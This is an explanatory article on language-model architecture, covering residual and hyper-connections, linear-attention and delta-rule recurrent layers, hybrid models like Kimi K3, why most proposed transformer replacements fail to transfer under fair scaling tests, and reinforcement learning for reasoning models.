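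Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that networks without shortcuts learn extremely slowly, but left the reason open. They thought vanishing gradients, a common explanation, were unlikely to be the cause, because their networks without shortcuts already used normalisation and had gradients of healthy size.

The shortcut barely changed accuracy with 18 layers but raised it by 3.5 percentage points with 34, so its benefit depended on scale. Kaiming He and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, so their results give no exponent.

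### Wider streams

In a network of residual blocks, the running sum that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) gives every earlier output the same weight. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several, usually four. With the streams as the rows of a matrix X, each layer computes

X_new = B·X + C·F(A·X)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams. Most of the benefit comes from B. The attention or feed-forward network F stays the same size, so there is little additional arithmetic.

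B can also make a signal explode, as gradients do in a plain recurrent network, because 60 layers multiply the signal by 60 such matrices. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured amplification of up to 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek fixed this by requiring B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1. For example, if two streams hold the values 1 and 3, and B has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the new values are 1.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 4. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so it holds at any depth. To produce B, the program makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting matrix meets the requirements only approximately, but the largest amplification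 fell to about 1.6.

In the 27-billion-parameter model, these manifold-constrained hyper-connections lowered the final loss by 0.021 nats compared with ordinary residual connections. If the reducible loss was about 0.8 nats and the exponent relating it to compute was about 0.09, both guesses, this drop is equivalent to training with roughly 1.3 times as much compute. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 59.0 to 63.4. Using four streams requires moving far more data, but after careful programming the design added only 6.7 percent to training time. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the design between all its transformer blocks.

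### Attention across layers

Moonshot's alternative, Attention Residuals, lets each layer choose among earlier outputs in the way that attention chooses among earlier tokens. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ α_i·v_i, with α_i proportional to exp(q_l · norm(v_i))

The v_i are the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers before l. Each layer has one learned query q_l, and norm rescales each output so that large outputs don't get more weight just because of their size. The weights α_i sum to 1. Every token uses the same query, but the weights differ from token to token because the outputs differ.

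Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. A simple version would triple the stored activations in training, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model that uses the method. The model's developers therefore add up the outputs within blocks of four transformer layers and let later layers select from the block totals. They also recompute some outputs instead of storing them.

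Moonshot puts the compute-equivalent gain at a factor of 1.25. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the overhead in K3 at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use, which would leave a net gain of about 1.2.

Neither revision appears to change the slope. Xie and colleagues compared models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the advantage of their method shrank slightly as compute grew. Three sizes are too few to be conclusive, but a steeper curve would have made the advantage grow. The gain reported for Attention Residuals is a single factor of 1.25, which describes a shift in the curve rather than a change in its slope. Liu and Gore's theory allows for a better exponent if layers build on one another smoothly instead of averaging out errors. Xie and colleagues' results give no sign that richer connections between layers produce this improvement.

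Moonshot says that K3's changes, including new attention layers and sparser experts, together give it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. A 1.25-fold gain would be about a quarter of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

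## Are recurrent networks coming back?

Kimi K3, Qwen 3.5 and several other large open models use recurrent layers in place of about three quarters of their full-attention layers. Unlike the LSTM, these layers can be trained in parallel. They still have a fixed-size memory, which loses exact details from earlier in a text, so designers keep some full attention. In matched tests, the best of these hybrids cost much less to run on long texts and need slightly less training compute to reach the same loss.

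### Attention without the softmax

The softmax is the reason a transformer needs a KV cache. Leaving out the division by √d, one head's output at token t is

o_t = Σ exp(k_i·q_t) v_i / Σ exp(k_i·q_t)

Both sums run over all tokens i up to t. Each exponential ties an earlier key to the current query, so the layer cannot combine the earlier tokens before it has the query. Linear attention uses the plain dot product instead of the exponential and drops the division. The query then comes out of the sum:

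o_t = Σ v_i (k_iᵀ q_t) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

Each product v_i k_iᵀ is a matrix, with every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. S_t is the sum of these matrices so far, and the layer can update it as each token arrives:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

This is a recurrence in which S stays the same size as the text grows. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S is a 128 × 128 matrix at both token ten and token one million.

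In the earlier example of "Anna lost her", the three keys and values give a state with rows (15, 0, 10, 5) and (5, 10, 0, 15). Multiplying this state by the query for "her", (2, 0, 2, 0), gives (50, 10), the same result as weighting the three values by their raw scores of 4, 0 and 2. Softmax attention gave (7.9, 2.1), which is much smaller but points in a similar direction.

### Decay gates and the delta rule

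A layer that can only add to its memory can't replace an old value with a new one. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 7, and the layer stores both values under the same key, a vector of length 1. A query for x then returns their sum, 10, instead of 7.

One remedy is a decay gate, a number α_t between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old state before each write. With α_t = 0.5, the query returns 8.5, which is closer, but everything else in the memory also shrinks by half.

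The delta rule is more selective. The layer first reads what the state currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The write strength β_t is between 0 and 1. With β_t = 1, the layer reads 3, adds 4, and later returns 7. Values stored under keys at right angles to k_t do not change. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S k_t and v_t, so the state works like a very small network that trains while the model reads its input.

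Most of the recent recurrent designs are variations on these two ideas. The formulas below follow the common notation of *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), with rows and columns swapped to match the equations above.

| Design | Update of the state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ |
| xLSTM, matrix version | S_t = f_t S_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ |
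| DeltaNet | S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_t = S_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ |

Mamba grew out of state-space models, equations that engineers use to describe systems that change over time. Mamba-2 has one decay rate per head. Mamba-3 also writes the previous token's key and value again at each step and rotates the keys by an amount that depends on the text.

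Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, developed the xLSTM with colleagues. It keeps the LSTM's forget gate f_t and input gate i_t but stores a matrix instead of a list of numbers. It also divides the output by a running total, which partly makes up for the missing softmax.

Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay rate with 128 separate rates, which form the diagonal of the matrix D_t. One part of the memory can then last for a whole document while another fades within a few tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia use separate gates for how much to erase and how much to write, whereas β_t controls both in the other delta-rule designs.

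It isn't clear yet which of the newest rules is best. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got the best overall results from their own design, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax attention with four delta-rule designs at 350 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, and Kimi Delta Attention had the lowest loss.

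### Why these layers train in parallel

An LSTM's gates depend on its previous hidden state, so it has to read a text one token at a time. In the newer designs, a layer computes its keys, values and gates from its input at each token and never from the state, so it can compute them for the whole text at once.

The update is also linear in S, so several steps collapse into one formula. For Mamba-2, two steps give

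S_2 = α_2 α_1 S_0 + α_2 v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ

Each token's contribution shrinks by the product of the later decay rates, and a program can compute all these products in advance. This doesn't work for an LSTM, which passes its hidden state through a nonlinear function at every step, so Danieli and colleagues had to guess all the states and correct them repeatedly.

In practice, programs split the text into chunks. Let Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of one chunk, one token per row, and let S be the state at the start of the chunk. Without decay, the outputs are

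O = Q Sᵀ + (Q Kᵀ ⊙ M) V

The first term accounts for everything before the chunk. The second is ordinary attention within the chunk, without the softmax, and M masks out later tokens. One more multiplication, VᵀK, gives the amount to add to S for the next chunk. The delta rule also requires solving a small system of equations, because each correction depends on the earlier corrections in the same chunk.

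Moonshot's program uses chunks of 16 tokens, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so a text of a million tokens takes 62,500 steps in sequence. More importantly, the chunks turn the work into matrix multiplications. Special units in an Nvidia H100 do these at about 990 trillion operations a second, compared with about 67 trillion for its general-purpose units.

Parallel training restricts what a layer can compute, because the layer's gates can't respond to what is already in memory. The xLSTM has a second kind of layer that keeps this ability but has to run in sequence.

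### What a fixed-size memory loses

A 128 × 128 state holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in one head. It can return values for more than 64 tokens, though, because the query supplies the key again at reading time. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, the state can return up to 128 different values exactly, since a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 such keys.

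Beyond that point the stored values interfere. Two random keys of length 1 have a dot product of about 0.09 in magnitude, so a query for one value also picks up a little of every other value. In a memory that only adds, the noise from n other tokens is about √(n/128) times as large as the value. With 128 other tokens the noise is as large as the value, and with 12,800 it is ten times as large. The softmax avoids most of this noise because its exponential can give one token thousands of times the weight of another.

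Trained layers don't use random keys, and decay and the delta rule remove much of the information that is no longer useful. But a recurrent layer has to discard information before the question arrives. If a prompt contains a telephone directory followed by a request for one person's number, nothing in the directory shows which entry to keep.

Jelassi and colleagues proved this in *Repeat After Me* (2024). A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so a model that has read a text and must repeat it from that state alone can reproduce at most 2^b different texts. There are V^n possible texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, so the chance of copying a random one correctly is at most 2^b/V^n. This bound falls towards zero once n exceeds b/log₂V. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length grows exponentially with the transformer's size.

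For the largest models, this bound is very loose. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers with 96 heads each, so its states hold about 109 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, they could in principle encode more than 100 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, far more than the million K3 accepts. Interference within each head and the choice of what to keep therefore limit K3 long before total capacity does.

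The update rule makes a large difference too. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained small two-layer networks on three artificial tasks: reversing a random sequence, looking up the values paired with several keys, and tracking 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention had the highest accuracy on all three as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed all three in this set-up.

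On ordinary text, the gap is clearest in tasks that need exact lookup. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (Badger, 2026) compared small models trained with equal compute. The transformer scored 21.1 on extracting facts from web pages, while Mamba-2 scored 2.3. On a reading test, the transformer scored 23.0 and Mamba-2 scored 10.2. But Mamba-2 was better at following instructions, scoring 25.7 to the transformer's 12.2.

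*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024), from Nvidia, found much the same at a larger scale, in models with 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying, on looking up numbers in a telephone directory and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

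### Why a few attention layers are enough

A full-attention layer keeps every key and value, so it can still find the right line of the directory after the question arrives. It then adds what it found to the residual stream, where all later layers can use it, so most layers don't need a complete record of their own.

The recurrent layers contribute too, by keeping track of a changing state while attention provides recall. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generation, cites a proof that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, alternating the two kinds of layer can solve formal problems that neither can solve alone. Recurrent layers also carry word order, because older tokens fade. Zhang and colleagues could therefore remove the position encoding from their attention layers, and their model then did better on long texts.

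To choose the proportion, they trained versions of one small model with the same compute and settings:

| Recurrent layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The difference between one and three recurrent layers per full-attention layer is too small to mean much, but three makes the model cheaper to run. With fifteen, the hybrid did worse than full attention alone. The comparison did not include a purely recurrent model.

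### Kimi Linear against full attention

The most careful public test of a hybrid at a realistic size is still one that Zhang and colleagues ran at Moonshot in 2025. They trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP per model. One model used full attention (the latent kind that DeepSeek developed) in every layer. The other two replaced it in three of every four layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with Kimi Delta Attention.

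| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

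Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that Kimi Linear beat full attention on every task, but their tables contain exceptions. Full attention did better on two of the long-text tests, LongBench v2 and Frames. After both models were instruction-trained, full attention also did better on EvalPlus and on LiveBench, a mixed test. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did slightly better than full attention on most of the short tests but worse on the long ones, even though long text is supposed to be the reason for building a hybrid.

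The differences in speed and memory use are much larger than the differences in scores. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear processed its input 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention model and generated text up to 6 times as fast, with a KV cache up to 75 percent smaller. Generation was faster partly because the smaller cache lets one machine process more texts at once. At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the two models processed input at about the same speed.

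The scaling experiment in *Kimi Linear* is the most relevant evidence on whether the hybrid offers a new performance curve. The researchers trained the hybrid and full attention at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted a line to each design's results. The hybrid's compute-equivalent gain was small, about 1.16, and the two lines were nearly parallel, with no sign of a steeper slope for the hybrid. If anything, the test slightly favored full attention, because the researchers tuned the settings for it and reused them unchanged for the hybrid. They used texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about training on long texts.

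Cerruti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, also found that hybrids generally reached a lower loss than purely recurrent models. Their hybrids trained more slowly.

### Kimi K3 and other large hybrids

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model at the time. Of its 93 attention layers, 69 are recurrent layers that use Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 use full attention. The model has three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, plus one extra full-attention layer at the end.

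*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates how much memory this saves. The 24 full-attention layers store about 28 KB per token, whereas 93 such layers would store about 107 KB. For a million tokens, the cache is about 28 GB instead of 107 GB. The recurrent states add 0.23 GB at any length, so the hybrid needs more memory than the full-attention version below about 2,900 tokens. The cache still grows with the text, which Badger counts as a drawback of every hybrid.

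Serving the model is also harder. When two requests begin with the same text, a server running an ordinary transformer can reuse the cached entries for the shared part. A recurrent state changes with every token, and the server can't run it backwards to the point where the requests diverge, so it has to save copies along the way. vLLM, a program for running language models, saves a copy of K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips. With these copies, the recurrent layers no longer use a constant amount of memory. Still, Moonshot reports that in coding work, more than 90 percent of the input to its own service is already in the cache.

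Moonshot's figure of about 2.5 for K3's gain in scaling efficiency over K2 combines the effects of recurrent layers, Attention Residuals, sparser experts, and better training and data recipes, and the company gives no breakdown. Kimi Linear's baseline is the right comparison for recurrence because K2 also used full latent attention in every layer. If the factor of 1.16 measured against that baseline holds at K3's size, recurrence accounts for about a sixth of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying it by the 1.25 for Attention Residuals gives 1.45, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for everything else. These estimates are rough because separately measured gains rarely multiply exactly, and K3 has about sixty times as many active parameters as the largest model in the scaling experiment. Even so, nothing Moonshot has published suggests that recurrence was the main source of the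 gain.

Other developers have made similar choices. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) also lists Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen 3.8. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 combine attention with Mamba layers. These releases show that several companies trust hybrids enough to spend large training budgets on them. They are weaker evidence of the quality of hybrids than Kimi Linear is, because each model also differs from its predecessors in data, size and training.

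Some developers are now cutting back the remaining full attention as well. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot kept the 69 recurrent layers and replaced full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to Raschka, each query in those 24 layers reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also combines Kimi Delta Attention with sparse attention.

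Purely recurrent models may have a niche where a program can check answers with little compute, as with code that has tests. Each attempt needs only a small, constant amount of memory, so a machine can run very many at once. Badger reports that his recurrent design produced text 12 times as fast as a comparable transformer and ran 170 times as many samples at the same time. With equal compute, the share of school mathematics problems for which at least one attempt was right rose by 30 percent. The models were small, however, and the gain is useful only if a person or program can recognise the right answer.

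### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax, another Chinese company, adopted recurrence early and then gave it up. Its hybrid model of January 2025, described in *MiniMax-01*, had 456 billion parameters and used softmax attention in one layer out of eight and linear attention in the rest. The company's reasoning model M1 had the same design, but M2, released in October 2025, used full softmax attention in every layer.

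MiniMax explained the decision in a post about M2. In small experiments, the hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At larger scale, it was clearly weaker at reasoning that combines information from different parts of a text, a weakness the benchmarks had not revealed. Finding such a weakness takes large models and expensive tests, so small experiments can't rule it out.

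The other reasons were practical. Recurrent layers were more sensitive to rounding errors, which made it harder to store the state in fewer bits. They also worked badly with systems that reuse shared text between requests or guess several tokens ahead. Much of the theoretical saving would therefore have disappeared in a real product.

It is debatable how much this counts against today's hybrids. MiniMax's linear attention had a fixed decay and no delta rule. The company also used seven recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, a ratio that did worse than three to one in Moonshot's test. Software for saving and reusing recurrent states has also improved since. Still, the objection about benchmarks applies to Kimi Linear too, since most tests in that comparison were of the kind that had misled MiniMax. K3's strong results on long programming tasks are somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside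 Moonshot can compare it with a full-attention version.

MiniMax has not returned to recurrence. SemiAnalysis lists MiniMax's later M3 as using sparse attention, the same general approach DeepSeek took in V4. The leading open developers thus agree that full attention in every layer takes too much compute on long texts, but they have not settled on a replacement.

### What is known of the closed models

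OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish much less about their designs. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model a transformer but withheld the rest of the architecture, citing competition and safety. The open models it released in August 2025 alternate full attention with sliding-window attention and have no recurrent layers, but its commercial models may differ. Google described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Anthropic has released no comparable description of its Claude models.

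A model described as a "transformer" may still contain recurrent layers, because some developers also use the word for hybrids. In the summer of 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3, which is made mostly of recurrent layers, 57.1 points on its index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a model can therefore come close to the best closed ones, but we can't tell from the scores whether those closed models contain recurrent layers themselves.

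## Why have most proposed replacements failed?

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer and several rivals to it. When other researchers retested them under equal conditions, most did no better than a good standard transformer. Many of the original claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines, and some real gains shrink or reverse in larger models. But a good design can also fail in small tests, especially if they reuse settings chosen for the transformer.

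### Published changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt published changes in a single Google codebase and trained them with the same data and settings. Their main table lists 51 variants of a transformer with 223 million parameters. Fifteen ended with a lower loss than the baseline, five of them by only about 0.01 or less. Some of the results were:

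| Change | Final loss | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU in the feed-forward network | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMS norm, a simpler normalisation | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, which blends several predictions | 1.821 | 2.24 |
| Product key memory, a large learned lookup table | 1.798 | 0.25 |
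| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 4.07 |
| Universal Transformer, which repeats one block of layers | 2.053 | 0.88 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters, slowed training, or came from people who worked in the same codebase. Of these, SwiGLU, RMS norm and mixture of experts later became common in large models, so the test was fairly good at finding lasting improvements.

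Errors in the rebuilt versions probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. To see whether poor settings were to blame, they tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the first attempt. The better one reduced the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at the same point.

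Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test at Tencent with 19 newer changes (they count 20, including the baseline). They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Average scores varied by about 0.2 percentage points across three baseline runs with different random seeds. With 19 comparisons, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one useless change passes an ordinary 5 percent significance test, so they used a stricter threshold.

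Two changes passed, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five made the model significantly worse. One of the two that passed, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Seven other promising changes still beat the baseline at that size, but their ranking changed, and the one that had done best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth. The smaller test was therefore a better guide to which changes would help than to how much they would help. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because all seven comparisons at 3 billion parameters relied on a single baseline run.

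### Gains that vanish at scale

Some designs look good only in small models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

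The Performer, an early form of linear attention, improved very little with size. Going from about 220 million to about 740 million parameters reduced its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Of the designs compared, the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, with a slope of 0.54, although other designs beat it at some sizes.

These slopes are rough measures of how the designs scale, because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, whatever its size, and did not subtract the irreducible loss. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, had a slope of only 0.23, the second lowest, partly because its largest version did worse than the next largest. Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled that version badly. Later studies found that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, so the slope understates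 how well the design scales.

The Performer's poor result didn't rule out linear attention either. Later versions with better memory updates work well in hybrid models.

### Weak baselines

A new design can seem better than it is when researchers compare it with an old or poorly tuned one. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens, began to replace convolutional networks in image recognition in about 2020. They benefited from such comparisons, because many papers compared them with the original ResNet, a convolutional network from 2015.

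In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested NFNet, a stronger convolutional network from about the same time as the first vision transformers. They trained it on about four billion labelled images, adjusted only simple settings such as the learning rate, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

| Network | Estimated pretraining time, TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
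|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 280,000 | 90.45% |

NFNets match vision transformers when compute is measured in chip time rather than counted operations, and Smith and colleagues say that NFNets do less well on chips other than the TPU-v4. Still, they found no strong evidence that vision transformers are better in a fair comparison. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already made a convolutional network competitive by combining design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately.

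A missing component can distort a comparison of language models in the same way. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared a standard transformer with three recurrent designs on five artificial tasks. Adding Canon layers, small components that let each token use information directly from neighbouring tokens, greatly changed the results.

Weak baselines explain why so many published gains disappear on retesting, but not why researchers have found so few designs that are clearly better than a strong transformer.

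### Chips, software and the cost of proof

One possible reason is the hardware lottery, the advantage the transformer gets from suiting modern chips and software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term and gives the example of the capsule network, an image-recognition design whose unusual operations run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for models that already have customers.

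Product key memory fits this explanation. It had a lower loss than the baseline but ran 14 times more slowly, and Narang and colleagues say their software ran it inefficiently. But most of the other rejected changes had a higher loss after the same number of training steps, a measure that doesn't depend on the chip's speed. Lightweight convolution ran 16 percent faster than the baseline and still did worse.

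The hardware lottery may matter more before any such test. Researchers are less likely to propose or keep developing a design that runs slowly on their chips, so it may never be tested. A standard architecture can also win because it is convenient. Smith and colleagues mention that a transformer can use similar components for images, text and other kinds of data.

The cost of a full-size test also favours the transformer. Tay and colleagues advise caution about using an expensive run to test a design that changes attention drastically. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely report which designs they abandoned or why. MiniMax's account of giving up its hybrid is an exception. For most other designs, outsiders can't tell whether they failed in a large model or nobody paid to try them in one.

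### Does the data set the slope?

If the training data determined the scaling exponent, a new architecture could shift the scaling line but not make it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that treat properties of the data as the main influence on scaling. The image results are consistent with this view, since two very different kinds of network reached similar accuracy with similar data and compute.

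But designs trained on the same text can have different slopes, as LSTMs and transformers did. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer example, a small change to a transformer's residual stream. At two points, the modified network normalises the stream and adds back the output of the early layers. The change needs almost no additional compute, and its compute-equivalent gain rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25 at 10^20.

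Chen and colleagues also used a different text collection to repeat the part of their work on a design that adds layers during training. The new data improved benchmark performance by a constant factor, which shifted the line, but the slope advantage from the design and its training method stayed about the same.

Liu and Gore's theory explains the failures better than data alone does. They argue that mechanisms common to today's transformers set the exponent. Most of the changes in the Google and Tencent tests kept those mechanisms, so at best they should have shifted the line without changing its slope. Chen and colleagues' result is a small exception. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain from their change to the residual stream by about 1.06, compared with at least 2.1 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

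### How tests can reject good designs

Chen and colleagues found the steeper slope only after tuning the changed network separately. The improvement disappeared when they used the ordinary transformer's settings. Reusing those settings is a common shortcut, and a laboratory that took it would have seen no reason to pursue the change.

The teams led by Narang and Zhao deliberately used the same settings for every design they tested. The Google researchers argue that a truly useful change shouldn't depend much on the settings. This approach is reasonable when looking for a simple improvement to an existing model, but it puts unusual designs at a disadvantage because the shared settings come from years of work on transformers.

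Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals had two of the worst results in the Tencent test, lowering the average score by 2.0 and 6.1 points. A developer relying on this test alone would have dropped both, yet DeepSeek-V4 uses a stabilised form of hyper-connections and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections because their codebase didn't support the full design, and the inventors of both methods had reported gains in much larger mixture-of-experts models. It isn't clear whether size, settings or implementation made the difference.

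Loss can be misleading as well. In the Tencent test, replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which computes each weight independently, raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. Stopping a test early can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that lower learning rates gave a lower loss for most of one training run, but a higher rate ended with a lower loss after the final reduction in learning rate.

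### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would tune both designs separately at several compute budgets, fit a line to each design's results and report the error in the difference between the slopes. If the new design's line were no steeper and no lower, there would be little reason to pursue it for training efficiency. If its line were clearly steeper, the design would deserve a larger run even if it performed worse at the smallest budgets.

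Wang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed a public procedure of this kind. It trains both designs on the same data at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. In the simplest version, researchers reuse the baseline's settings and train one model per budget, which takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total. In the most thorough version, they try four to six model sizes at each budget, with perhaps 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size. That takes 64 to 96 times as much compute, or about 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 7,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. A large company can easily do this, but many university groups can't, and the simplest version has the same weakness that kept Chen and colleagues from seeing the steeper slope.

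Five budgets would be enough to detect a large change in slope. If random variation changes each measured loss by about 0.005 nats, as it did between repeated runs of the Google baseline, and the reducible loss is about 1 nat, the standard error of the difference between two fitted slopes is about 0.002. The early transformer's exponent was 0.022 higher than the LSTM's, or 11 times that error, so the test would easily detect another improvement of that size. But one study found a difference of only about 0.002 between dense models and mixtures of experts, which the test could easily miss.

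This calculation assumes equally good tuning and a known irreducible loss. Real fits can be much less certain. *Complex KDA* (2026), which estimates all the scaling law's parameters together, puts one exponent for a standard transformer at 0.403, with confidence bounds from 0.325 to 0.458. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by fixing both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture. That gives a more reliable estimate of how far a new design shifts the line, but it assumes that the slope doesn't change.

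Researchers can also check a fit by predicting the loss of a run beyond the fitted range. Wang and colleagues did this for runs up to about ten times larger than those they had fitted, with errors below 0.5 percent, but even errors this small matter when comparing designs. In the largest runs, the prediction was 0.31 percent too high for one architecture and 0.49 percent too low for the other, so the predicted difference between them was off by about 0.02 nats. With a reducible loss of 0.8 nats and an exponent of 0.09, that error is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute, which is as large as many of the gains such tests are meant to measure.

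## What raised performance while the architecture changed little?

The clearest recent jump in AI performance came from reasoning models, which developers created by changing how they train and run language models. By one rough estimate, this change improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the best models have improved about twice as fast as before. Architecture still mattered, because long reasoning requires a model that can use text from much earlier and store it in little memory.

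### Learning from checked answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. One common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight, each with its full working.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
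3. The program subtracts the average reward of the group. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the scores.

Training can reward a model for correct final answers without anyone grading its intermediate steps. If checking a sum or abandoning a dead end tends to produce right answers, the model does it more often. This training changes only the model's weights, not its layers or how they are connected.

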